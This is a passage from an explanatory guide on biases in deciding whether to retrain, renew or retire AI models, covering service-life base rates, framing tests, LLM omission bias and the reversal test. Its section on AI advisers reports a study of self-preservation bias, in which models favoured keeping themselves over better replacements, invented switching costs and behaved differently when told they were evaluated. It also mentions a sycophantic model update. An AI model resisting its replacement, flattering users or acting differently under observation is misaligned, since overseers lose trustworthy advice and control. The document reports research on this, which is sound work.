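| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October) | 22 October 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 16 |
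| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

The median is 14 months, and nine of the eleven models lasted between 12 and 17. The hypothetical company plans to run its model for 18 months, but only two of these models lasted that long. If its model is now 12 months old, the team might expect four more months of use instead of the planned six, because the nine Claude models that lasted longer than 12 months had a median of 16. With a 10% chance of failure and a rollback after one week, retraining would then prevent an expected 710,000 harmful answers instead of 1.07 million. That difference could affect the decision if customers have to do a lot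 of work to adapt to the new version.

Figures from this class also go out of date quickly. The median service life was 16 to 17 months for the six models with 2024 dates and 13 months for the five with 2025 dates. The 13-month figure understates recent service lives because it leaves out models that are still running. One of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, will last about 16 months or more because of the notice Anthropic must give.

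The estimate would differ for another provider. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule gave GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini exactly 18 months each. Those figures follow Microsoft's standard rule and are plans rather than outcomes, so a forecaster shouldn't mix them with the Claude figures. At the other extreme, Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks.

None of these figures show how long a company should keep a model. Anthropic's record mostly shows when one provider needed the machines, not when a model began to do more harm than good.

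### Moved dates, reversed withdrawals and failed retraining

A company that announces a retirement date may want to know how likely it is to keep that date. The Google postponements described earlier each delayed a retirement by roughly four to five and a half months. The company cannot estimate how often providers postpone from these cases alone, because Google moved the date in every one. It would also need to count the retirement dates that providers kept.

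Providers' current pages are a poor source for that count. Microsoft's schedule gives only the latest date for each model. Anthropic publishes a history of its announcements but updates old entries. The September 2024 entry, for instance, now recommends Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not exist until a year later. If Anthropic had also changed a retirement date in an old entry, a reader might not be able to tell. A researcher would need copies of these pages saved on different dates.

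Reversed withdrawals present the same difficulty. For example, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to ChatGPT in August 2025, days after removing it. The number of reversals means little without the number of withdrawals that providers could have reversed but did not. The team should also record how long each reversal took and whether the provider restored access for everyone, because a withdrawal that a company can undo in a day is much less risky than one it cannot undo.

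GPT-4o's major updates form a very small reference class for estimating how often retraining fails. If the update that OpenAI rolled back was one of five, the failure rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 72%. The class is also biased, since GPT-4o comes to mind because one of its updates failed so publicly. The 20% figure is therefore only an illustration of how to use a base rate.

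A better reference class would include every retraining of a deployed model at several companies, with the harm measured before and after. Developers hold most of this information in their own release records. The UK government's *TAG A1.2 cost estimation* encourages transport bodies to collect forecasts and final costs at each milestone for this purpose. An AI developer could similarly record the predicted chance of failure before each update and the measured result a month later.

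### Recalculating the retraining decision

If the team replaces its 10% with the illustrative 20%, the expected number of harmful answers after retraining is 0.8 × 100,000 + 0.2 × 600,000 = 200,000 a month. That is a third more than the engineers expected but a third less than the 300,000 from leaving the model alone. With a rollback after one week, the expected number is 155,000 in the first month and 140,000 in each later month. Retraining then prevents about 1.9 million harmful answers over a year, compared with 2.15 million at 10%.

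The team can still use its engineers' estimate. Flyvbjerg explains that the method moves the forecaster's best guess towards the average for the class, by an amount that depends on how well similar guesses have predicted past results. If the engineers have no record of accurate forecasts, the team should use the class average of 20%. If their record justifies moving only halfway, it should use 15%, which gives an expected 175,000 harmful answers a month without a rollback.

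The break-even point found earlier, a 40% chance of failure, comes from a general formula that the team can reuse when its other estimates change. Let *L* be the monthly harm from leaving the model alone, *S* the harm if retraining succeeds and *F* the harm if it fails. The two options are equal when the chance of failure is

*p* = (*L* − *S*) / (*F* − *S*)

Knowing the break-even point makes the shortage of data less serious, because the team only needs to know whether the true failure rate is below 40%. Ten comparable retrainings with one failure, or six with none, would rule out a rate of 40% or more at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20%, the team would need about 70 cases.

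However, the 40% depends on forecasts of how much a successful retraining helps and how much a failed one hurts, and these could be just as optimistic.

| Harmful answers if retraining works | Harmful answers if it fails | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 40% |
| 2% | 6% | 25% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 12.5% |

In the last row, retraining is still the better choice at the engineers' 10% but not at the illustrative 20%. The team should therefore collect the size of each past improvement and failure, as well as the number of failures. Rail planners overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs, so correcting only the costs would have left their plans too optimistic.

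A rollback raises the break-even point to 73% over the first month, as calculated earlier. The hypothetical team should use that figure only if it has evidence that it would notice the failure and could restore the old version in time. The Edinburgh planners counted on precautions that nobody had yet tested. The team would have better grounds for using the figure if it rehearsed the rollback and checked that its monitoring detects a deliberately bad version.

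### How a reference class can mislead

When data are scarce, people tend to reason from one memorable case, which for a team considering retraining is likely to be the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Kahneman and colleagues warn that reasoning from one or a few analogies almost always leads to faulty conclusions, and suggest asking for more examples, such as five recent ones. In *The outside view*, Collins cites a study of private equity investors which found that forecasts based on an outside view were better than those based on a few familiar analogies. Five cases would not give the team a reliable base rate, but they might remind it that some updates go well.

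Narrowing the class to cases that share more features with the present one makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as researchers matched more features, but less reliable because the classes shrank. This trade-off is severe in AI because developers change their training methods from one generation to the next, so a failure rate from 2024 may be of little use in judging an update in 2026. One compromise is to keep the older cases but give more weight to those most like the present one, provided that the team sets the weights before it looks at the outcomes.

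A team that knows the outcomes of past cases can pick a class of cases that supports the decision it already prefers. For example, engineers who want to retrain could count only routine updates, while colleagues who object could count only updates that made the news. The person choosing the class should write down the criteria before looking at the outcomes, then repeat the calculation with one broader class and one narrower one. If all three results are below the break-even point, the choice of class doesn't affect the decision. If they fall on both sides of it, the decision depends on the choice of class, and the team should look for more cases or run a small trial.

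Past decisions can also carry the bias that the team is trying to correct. If earlier teams were reluctant to act, they may have retrained their models only when the harm had become obvious, perhaps in a hurry. Their failure rate would then be higher than the rate for a carefully planned retraining, and a team that used it uncorrected would become reluctant too. Public records also distort the rate, because a company is more likely to announce a failure that users have noticed than a routine success, and failures that nobody noticed are missing. A developer's own records include the routine successes but still omit the unnoticed failures.

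A team with omission bias is most likely to make the mistake of looking up a base rate only for acting. The running example assumes that the model will keep giving harmful answers at 3% if left alone, but the rate could rise as users bring new kinds of questions, or fall as they learn what to avoid. The team should therefore also check what happened to comparable models that nobody retrained. If the rate had risen to 4% in half of those cases and stayed at 3% in the rest, leaving the model alone would produce an expected 350,000 harmful answers a month, and the break-even chance of failure would rise from 40% to 50%.

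Comparable past cases cannot settle the objection that retraining might wrong the model. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an earlier retraining harmed a model, so the absence of recorded harm is not evidence that there was none.

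## Asking the same question as "withdraw?" and as "renew?"

Two reviewers who agree on every estimate can still reach different decisions if one is asked whether to withdraw a model and the other whether to renew it. Framing inversion tests for this by putting each question to half of the reviewers. The test is easy to run, but few companies have enough reviewers to measure the effect reliably, and there is little evidence that considering both versions improves people's decisions.

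### How to run the comparison

Someone with no vote in the decision writes two versions of the question. Both come with the same evidence and offer the same two outcomes on the same dates.

| | "Withdraw?" version | "Renew?" version |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The model stays in service until 1 March 2028 | The model leaves service on 1 March 2027 |
| Question | Should we withdraw it on 1 March 2027? | Should we renew it until 1 March 2028? |
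| "Yes" means | Withdraw | Keep |
| "No" means | Keep | Withdraw |

The organiser randomly splits the reviewers between the two versions of the question, making sure that people in the same role, such as engineers, don't all get the same one. Each reviewer answers alone and in writing, with a one-sentence reason, before anyone discusses the case. The organiser then records each answer as "keep" or "withdraw" and compares the two groups.

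The comparison works only if there is no third option. A reviewer who wants the engineers to retrain the model might reject withdrawal because the fault is fixable and reject renewal because it is not yet fixed, and those answers are consistent. The company should therefore decide about retraining first, or state in both versions whether it will happen.

Reviewers may also know the real default, which is what will happen to the model if nobody decides. If the model has a published end date, the half who are asked "withdraw?" have to imagine that it has none, and some will answer the real question instead. Others may treat the default as a hint about what management wants. The company can reduce both problems by running the comparison before it announces the default.

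### An example with ten reviewers

Suppose five reviewers are asked whether to withdraw a model and three say no, while five others are asked whether to renew it and four say no. By majority vote, the first group would keep the model and the second would withdraw it, so whoever words the agenda could determine the result.

If the version made no difference, the share rejecting withdrawal and the share rejecting renewal would add up to about 100%, because each reviewer would reject one option and accept the other. Here they add up to 140% (60% + 80%). If the two groups hold similar views, the extra 40 points are the share of reviewers who would reject both options minus the share who would accept both. If nobody would accept both, four of the ten would say no to whichever question they were asked, two would always keep the model and four would always withdraw it.

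Omission bias would produce this pattern, but it could also arise by chance. If the version had no effect and four of the ten reviewers would keep the model regardless, dividing the ten at random would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, 52% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 40-point gap runs from 16 points in the opposite direction to 73 points. If the true gap were 40 points, the company would need about 50 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

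With ten people, the result is more useful for starting a discussion than as a measurement. The organiser can then give each reviewer the other version. Anyone who says no to both has to change one answer or explain how the two cases differ. This step needs no statistics, because each person's two answers either agree or conflict. But people may remember their first answer and match it, so agreement is weak evidence of how they would have answered the second version alone.

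Neither step shows which decision is right. For the final vote, the company can use active choice, with "keep until 1 March 2028" and "withdraw on 1 March 2027" as the two options.

### Would we launch this model today?

Asking the question both ways can miss status quo bias. Someone who prefers the current model because it is current will reject withdrawal and accept renewal, so their answers look consistent. The company can expose this bias by asking whether it would launch the model today, given everything it now knows, if the model were not already running.

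The comparison resembles the road safety experiment that Xiao and colleagues repeated, in which only some participants were told which option was the current policy. The launch question likewise avoids presenting the current model as the status quo, but it also leaves out some real drawbacks of replacing it.

Suppose the hypothetical model still gives harmful answers in 3% of conversations and a successor does so in 2%. Keeping the old model for another year would produce 1.2 million more harmful answers. If the team wants to renew the old model but would not launch it today, the reason must be something that deployment created, as in the earlier test of objections to retraining, and must outweigh the extra harm. Otherwise the preference for renewal is probably status quo bias.

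The launch question can also make a team too willing to withdraw a model, because declining to launch is a form of inaction and omission bias therefore works against the old model. In a fairer version, the team imagines that neither model is in service and that it must release one. The team should then add back the transition costs and any welfare concern that arises only because the old model already exists and is in use.

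### What experiments show about wording and active choice

*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) tested defaults and wording with 1,920 Americans. On an imaginary registration form, 62.5% agreed to donate their organs when "no" was already selected, 73.5% when "yes" was, and 69.7% when nothing was selected and they had to choose. The original 2003 study found a much larger gap between the two defaults, 42% against 82%.

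Active choice removed the default, and the result fell between the other two, but wording still affected answers. In a second task, people said whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. With no default, 93.4% agreed to be contacted when the option read "Notify me", but only 25.3% did when it read "Do NOT notify me". The gap was no smaller than when the form had an answer selected in advance.

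When the researchers offered information about organ donation instead, the effect reversed. Across all the default conditions, 24.9% accepted under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative one. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that positive wording makes people look harder for a justification, which raises acceptance of attractive options and lowers it for unattractive ones.

Misreading may be a simpler explanation. Each task began with an ordinary question, such as whether the person would like more information, followed by the negative option. If roughly three quarters of those who saw the negative wording overlooked the "NOT" and answered the opening question, that would explain the results of both tasks, including the reversal. The researchers think confusion is unlikely because the answers were similar under all three defaults, but people could have made the same mistake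 under each.

For a company, the safest lesson is to avoid negatives, so a ballot should offer "keep" and "withdraw", not "renew" and "do not renew". Even then, how much wording will matter is hard to predict. In *On the process and value of direct close replications*, Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025) discuss their earlier attempt to repeat eight well-known comparisons between choosing an option and rejecting one. Only two of the eight results replicated.

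The same study tested whether people would agree more readily if their consent lasted only three years. The difference, 70.3% against 65.8%, was small enough to be due to chance. A company shouldn't assume that reviewers will find a one-year renewal much easier to approve than a permanent one.

Chandrashekar and colleagues gave each person only one wording, so their results can't show whether answering both would have helped. The closest test of that idea used language models.

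### Language models as advisers

Language models can show human biases, which matters when a team asks one whether to renew a product, particularly if the team expects software to be unbiased. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found such biases when they compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favoured inaction more than people did in the moral dilemmas, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

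Some of the dilemmas set self-interest against helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose to help about half the time, whether or not this required action. The language models also recommended helping about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

The language models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. In everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the language models. If a company's human reviewers had a 4.6-point gap, detecting it reliably would require about 3,700 of them.

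A tendency to say "no" is easy to mistake for omission bias, because "no" often means leaving things alone. A team can separate the two by asking four questions instead of two, each in a new conversation.

| Situation and question | Omission bias favours | A tendency to say "no" favours |
|---|---|---|
| No end date: "Should we withdraw it?" | Keeping | Keeping |
| No end date: "Should we leave it in service?" | Keeping | Withdrawal |
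| Sunset date: "Should we renew it?" | Withdrawal | Withdrawal |
| Sunset date: "Should we let it expire?" | Withdrawal | Keeping |

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without this training and a version given different training, on data from psychology experiments, had neither. This comparison covered one family of models, so other developers' training may have different effects.

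The study did not measure whether people follow such advice. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants trusted human advisers more than language models, but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas. A biased answer could therefore influence a review even if the reviewers say they are sceptical of it.

### The OMIT benchmark

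*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of omission bias, with 218 scenarios that each come in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will end the deer's suffering only if the driver tells him to. In the second, the friend is about to do so unless the driver stops him. Answering "no" means the driver does nothing in either version, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

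The same scheme fits a decision about an AI model:

| "Withdraw?" | "Renew?" | Outcome preferred | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep, then withdraw | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Withdraw, then keep | Action bias |
| No | Yes | Keep both times | Consistent |
| Yes | No | Withdraw both times | Consistent |

The benchmark reports the share of scenarios in each of the three classes, and the shares add up to 100%. Among the eight language models in the main test, omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also had the most action bias, at 23%, so it was not the most consistent model. In three model families, the larger version had less omission bias than the smaller one.

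These rates are higher than a typical set of dilemmas would produce. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 usable pairs from five philosophical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept the pairs where at least two viewpoints consistently preferred opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged 30% on the pairs they kept and about 17% on a random sample from the full set. The benchmark also can't separate omission bias from the general tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, because "no" means inaction in both versions.

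The researchers then tried four instructions to reduce the bias. The table shows averages for the eight language models.

| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against your first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
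| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning cut omission bias by 16 points but raised action bias by 8, so consistency improved by only about 8 points. Stating a principle first had a similarly mixed effect. Results also varied widely between models. When the smaller Llama 3.1 model was told to state a principle first, its omission bias rose from 49% to 90%.

Imagining the default reversed, which is close to doing framing inversion in one's head, had the worst result. Lee and colleagues suggest that both unsuccessful instructions made the language model commit to an answer first and then rationalise it. They never showed it the other version in that test, so the result doesn't count against asking both real questions in separate conversations, and it may not hold for people. It is still a reason to have reviewers write down what would justify keeping the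 AI model under review before they answer.

Warnings about bias may not help. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that debiasing instructions greatly reduced the tendency to pick whichever option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgement tasks that included status quo bias. That figure combines several biases, so the effect on status quo bias alone could be different.

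Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also alter a language model's moral judgements. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (2025) concludes that looking for the least biased prompt may be futile, because models react differently. A team should therefore vary the order and labels as well as the question, and disregard advice that changes with them.

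Stable advice can still be wrong. An adviser that recommends renewal for every model would pass the consistency test. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a similar point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### When an AI system advises on its own replacement

The adviser may also be the model under review. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models 1,000 invented upgrade decisions. Each model considered the same test scores twice, once in the role of the system in service and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The replacement always had the better average score, by up to five percentage points.

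The researchers measured how often a language model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but recommended the upgrade when it played the replacement. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that did not reason before answering. When playing the old system, models often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

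A language model may be arguing for whichever side the instructions assign to it, so this does not prove that it wants to survive. The researchers say that their measure captures choices, not motives. They also had language models compare the two systems as neutral judges. When the improvement was small, these judges often kept the old system, so some reluctance to upgrade was ordinary caution. But among the language models with the highest rates, the neutral verdicts agreed much more with the answers given as the replacement than with those given as the system in service, so most of the distortion came from the role of the system in service.

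Six language models still changed their recommendation to suit their role in 31–78% of cases when the old system was a known security risk. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the old system reduced the rate in both models tested this way. An AI adviser might therefore accept retraining more readily than withdrawal, even if both would prevent the same harm.

A low rate isn't always reassuring. In tests that used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor from Google 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude scored higher. A company could therefore get biased advice from the model under review or from another model by the same developer.

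It is safer to use an adviser from another developer, call the candidates "system A" and "system B", and repeat the question with the labels swapped. The test should also look like ordinary work, because telling one reasoning model it was being evaluated cut its rate from 33% to 20%. The company can still ask the model under review what it would prefer, as Anthropic does before retiring a model. The company should record the answer with the welfare objections, where reviewers can treat it as a possible interest of the model rather than as neutral advice about users.

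## The reversal test

Framing inversion can miss status quo bias, so a team may also need the reversal test. In this test, anyone who rejects both raising and lowering a quantity has to explain why its current value is the best one. Bostrom and Ord designed the test in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for a debate about using genetic engineering to raise human intelligence. It suits quantities that can go up or down, such as how often a model agrees with its users, but it helps little with a choice between keeping a model and withdrawing it.

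### Why the present value is unlikely to be the best

Some people believe that even a safe way of raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good. Most of them presumably also think that lowering it would be harmful. Bostrom and Ord point out that these two opinions together imply that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

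On a smooth graph of overall benefit against some quantity, a small enough move uphill is an improvement wherever the line slopes. Small moves in both directions do harm only at a peak. When the quantity has a wide range of possible values, the graph usually has few peaks, or local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were at one, unless something had put it there. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease has to explain what makes the present value so good. If that person can't, others have reason to suspect status quo bias, though this doesn't prove it.

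Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers in which one group had a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred the combination they already had, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. It would be a surprising coincidence if both groups already had the service that suited most of them. Some customers may have adapted to their supply, for example by buying a generator, so part of the preference could have been reasonable.

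The size of the change matters too. Suppose the best value of a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 80, harm grows at the same rate on both sides of it, and the present value is 60. Moving one point up or down is harmful in both directions only if the best value is within half a point of 60, which has a 2.5% chance. The chance is 12.5% for moves of 5 points and 50% for moves of 20 points. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that their test gives a less definite verdict on large changes. A team will learn most from the test by asking about small changes.

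### Applying the test to agreement and length of service

Suppose users of the hypothetical health model often suggest explanations for their symptoms, and the model agrees with 60% of these explanations. An engineer thinks the model agrees too readily and proposes retraining it to agree with 55%. A colleague objects that users will find it argumentative and stop confiding in it. The team should then ask the colleague whether raising the rate to 65% would be an improvement.

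| 55% would be | 65% would be | What the colleague should do |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Better | Argue for raising the rate |
| Better | Worse | Support the engineer's proposal |
| Worse | Worse | Explain why 60% is best |
| Better | Better | Explain why 60% is unusually bad |

The last row catches people who like change for its own sake.

A colleague in the third row may reply that a model can agree with its users too much or too little, which is true but shows only that the best rate is between 0% and 100%. A useful reply would include evidence about 60% in particular. For example, clinicians might have read a sample of conversations and found that about 60% of the users' explanations were right, and that these were mostly the ones the model had accepted.

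The team can run the test in one meeting. Beforehand, someone writes down the quantity, its current value and the size of the change to consider. As in framing inversion, each reviewer then answers alone and in writing before any discussion. Anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease also gives a reason.

The reversal test also applies to how long a model stays in service. Someone who thinks that 12 months and 24 months would both be worse than the planned 18 should be able to say why. Microsoft's use of 18 months is a weak reason, because Microsoft chose the figure for its own models and customers. A calculation would be better. Suppose the team's retrained model has 10 million conversations a month and gives harmful answers in 1% of them. The best replacement would do so in 2% of conversations in month 12, but its rate falls by 0.1 percentage points every month, so the two models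 are equal in month 22. Moving all the users in month 18 would cause 100,000 more harmful answers than moving them in month 22, while waiting until month 24 would cause only 10,000 more. On these figures, 24 months is better than 18, so the team has a reason to keep the model longer.

Bostrom and Ord describe a case in which experts avoided this question. The US President's Council on Bioethics listed several problems that much longer human lives might bring. It then considered whether lifespans were already too long. It said it would not want to shorten them, and also denied that the present average was ideal. But it did not explain why both a longer and a shorter life would be worse.

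### Four ways to defend the present value

Bostrom and Ord discuss four arguments that could meet the challenge. They reject all four for intelligence but accept that some succeed elsewhere.

The argument from evolutionary adaptation is that natural selection has already brought a trait to its best value. The argument works for the ratio of heart size to body size. It requires that the trait plays the same role today as it did for our distant ancestors, that its drawbacks have not changed, that evolution had enough time to reach the best value, and that what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. A sweet tooth fails these conditions because it was useful when food was scarce and is harmful where sugar is cheap.

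For an AI model, the equivalent is deliberate tuning. If engineers tried several rates of agreement and kept the one that worked best, there is a reason to keep the present rate. But similar conditions apply. Today's users must resemble the people in the engineers' tests, and the score the engineers maximised must reflect what users need. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, may have failed the second condition. If the 60% rate was a by-product of training for something else, this defence doesn't apply.

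Transition costs can justify leaving a quantity alone even when another value would be better. Bostrom and Ord's examples are the American reluctance to adopt metric units and an imaginary treatment that makes everyone four inches taller. The extra height would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. Bostrom and Ord warn that people tend to overstate such costs, and they note that school curricula change often and for trivial reasons. A company that updates its model every few months is in a similar position, since its customers already have to cope with changes.

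The argument from risk is that a change might turn out much worse than expected. Bostrom and Ord reply that it might also turn out much better, so uncertainty favours the current value only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. In the running example, the chance of success reduces the expected number of harmful answers by 180,000 a month and the chance of failure adds 30,000. The argument fails here because the expected gain is six times the expected loss. It could succeed for a model that already gives very few harmful answers, because successful retraining could prevent little harm and failed retraining could still cause a lot.

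A person-affecting view in ethics holds that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. Someone who holds this view may see no reason to create cleverer people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord answer that people alive now would also gain from being cleverer, or from having cleverer children to look after them. The view makes little difference to how a company should treat its users, because the same users exist whichever model serves them, but it matters more if the model itself has interests.

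### The double reversal test

Intuitions about drawbacks and risks can be biased too, so Bostrom and Ord added a second version of the test. In their example, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and most people would want everyone to have it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. But letting the poison disappear has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned. If that result is good, Bostrom and Ord argue, the therapy would have been good without the poison.

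The example separates two meanings of "status quo". People have a reason to accept the therapy if they want to preserve the present level of intelligence, and a reason to let the poison disappear if they want to avoid interfering. Acting on both reasons leads to a cleverer population.

The hypothetical team could imagine a new feature that lets the model see a user's earlier conversations. In this scenario, a fault in the feature is about to make the model agree more often, and retraining could cancel the effect.

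| | Agreement without retraining | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 60% | 60% |
| During the fault | 70% | 60% |
| After the fault | 60% | 50% |

The team would probably retrain the model to hold the rate at 60%. When engineers later repaired the fault, the rate would fall to 50%. If nobody would then want to retrain the model again so that it agreed with users more, the team has a reason to lower the rate to 50% now, without any fault. But if clinicians found that the model was rejecting correct explanations at 50%, the team would want to restore the old rate, and the test would support keeping it at 60%.

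A variant of the test checks whether the team's worry about retraining is about risk. Suppose a fault were going to raise harmful answers from 3% to 5%, and retraining had its usual 90% chance of removing two percentage points and 10% chance of adding three. Leaving the model alone would mean 500,000 harmful answers a month, and retraining would mean an expected 350,000. The expected reduction of 150,000 is the same as it is without the fault. If a team would accept the gamble to get back to a familiar 3% but refuse it to get from 3% to 1%, the odds don't explain its refusal.

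The last step of the double test has a weakness, because keeping the new rate requires no action. A reviewer with omission bias would refuse to retrain the model to restore the old rate of 60%, even if that rate had been better. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that causing an outcome and allowing it may differ morally, but they are interested only in consequences, which are the same in both cases. A team can reduce the problem by imagining that, once the fault has gone, someone must formally approve one of the two rates.

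The philosopher Christian Weidemann has objected that the double test can obscure transition costs, which are often the real issue. Bostrom and Ord claim that a verdict in the double test already takes these costs into account, but this is only partly true. Suppose that customers would need 300 days of work to adapt to a lower rate of agreement, and that each retraining takes the company 200. Once the fault has gone, reversing the new rate would take the company 200 days and save customers 300, so the team would leave it in place if its benefit were worth more than 100 days. Retraining today would take 500 days in total, so the team should do it only if the benefit is worth more than that. For any benefit between 100 and 500 days, the double test favours a change that isn't worth making.

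The double reversal test can help a team decide whether a different value would be better, but the team still needs an ordinary calculation to decide whether the change is worth the cost and the risk. This second question matters little in Bostrom and Ord's example because they assume that the therapy is safe and cheap, but retraining is neither.

### Where the tests do not apply

Bostrom and Ord designed the tests for continuous quantities. Withdrawal is a yes-or-no choice, so someone who opposes it has no opposite change to consider. The team can sometimes ask about a quantity instead, such as the withdrawal date or the share of conversations that go to the successor. This helps only if the current value is between the ends of its range. If the old model now handles every conversation, its share can only fall. The argument from rarity also fails at the ends of a range, because those values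 are often the best. For example, a successor that is better for everybody should handle every conversation.

The rate of harmful answers is a quantity, but the reversal test doesn't help here because nobody on the team thinks 2% would be worse than 3%. Those who oppose retraining object to its risk, its cost or the act itself, and the team has to examine those objections directly.

The test also can't settle objections of principle, such as the belief that altering a model would be wrong whatever the result. Bostrom and Ord concede that their method can't fully address such views, although it can check any predictions about consequences that come with them. Opponents of a change can also pass the test by being consistent. Michael Sandel, for example, opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose. He seems to think that parents already control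 too much, so he would welcome a change that gave them less control.

### Objections to shifting the burden of proof

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the test and clarify the burden of proof it creates. He also argues that they overlooked one way of meeting that burden and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

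The complaint about clarity is fair, because Bostrom and Ord ask defenders of the present value for "some good reason" in one place and "a convincing argument" or "a strong justification" in others. These standards would lead to different decisions. If the colleague who objects to 55% has to convince everyone that 60% is best, the engineer will win whenever evidence is scarce, even with a weak case. It would be fairer to hold both to the same standard. If neither has more than an impression, the team can try 55% on a small share of conversations.

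People who can't explain a preference may still have a good reason for it. An experienced reviewer may have seen an earlier change go wrong without being able to say what the two cases have in common, while an articulate colleague can invent a reason for 60%. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence of bias. Before discounting a reviewer's view, the team could ask them for a few real conversations in which a lower rate would have done harm.

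Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, made a more basic objection in 2007. People who want a change normally have to show that it is needed, and he thought Bostrom and Ord had reversed this rule by making others justify their lack of interest in a speculative future. He compared this to creationists demanding that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt. The objection is weaker for a deployed model, because the engineer can point to conversations that are already going badly.

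Nordmann also rejected the idea that a human being is a collection of parameters that can each be improved separately. A version of his objection applies to AI models, whether or not they resemble people. Retraining a model to agree less might also make it refuse more questions or sound colder to frightened users. Interactions of this kind may have caused OpenAI's April 2025 failure.

Bostrom and Ord can reply that their test concerns the overall consequences of a change, so a reviewer should count the side effects. Linked behaviours also make it less likely that the present model is the best possible one, because that would require that no combination of changes could improve it, but they make an improvement much harder to find. A reviewer might accept that a better model exists and still have good reason to doubt that this retraining would produce one.

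### Would a model's interest in not being altered meet the burden?

Some of the staff in the running example object to retraining for the model's sake. If a model has an interest in not being altered, raising or lowering its rate of agreement would go against that interest. These staff can therefore oppose both changes without claiming that 60% is best. Their objection resembles a transition cost that falls on the model, and it is a legitimate kind of answer to the reversal test.

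Whether it is a sufficient answer depends on how strong the interest is and what exactly it protects. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar question about people, since a very large increase in intelligence might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. But they note that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them. By analogy, a five-point change in how often a model agrees with users is much less likely to be a serious wrong than retraining that gives it a new character. The analogy is limited because children develop partly through their own choices, while a company would impose the change on the model.

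The imaginary fault can help staff say what they are trying to protect. Retraining the model to keep its agreement at 60% would preserve its behaviour by changing its weights. Staff who accept that retraining care about the model's behaviour or character, while those who reject it care about the weights themselves, or about the process of changing them, and should also object to routine updates.

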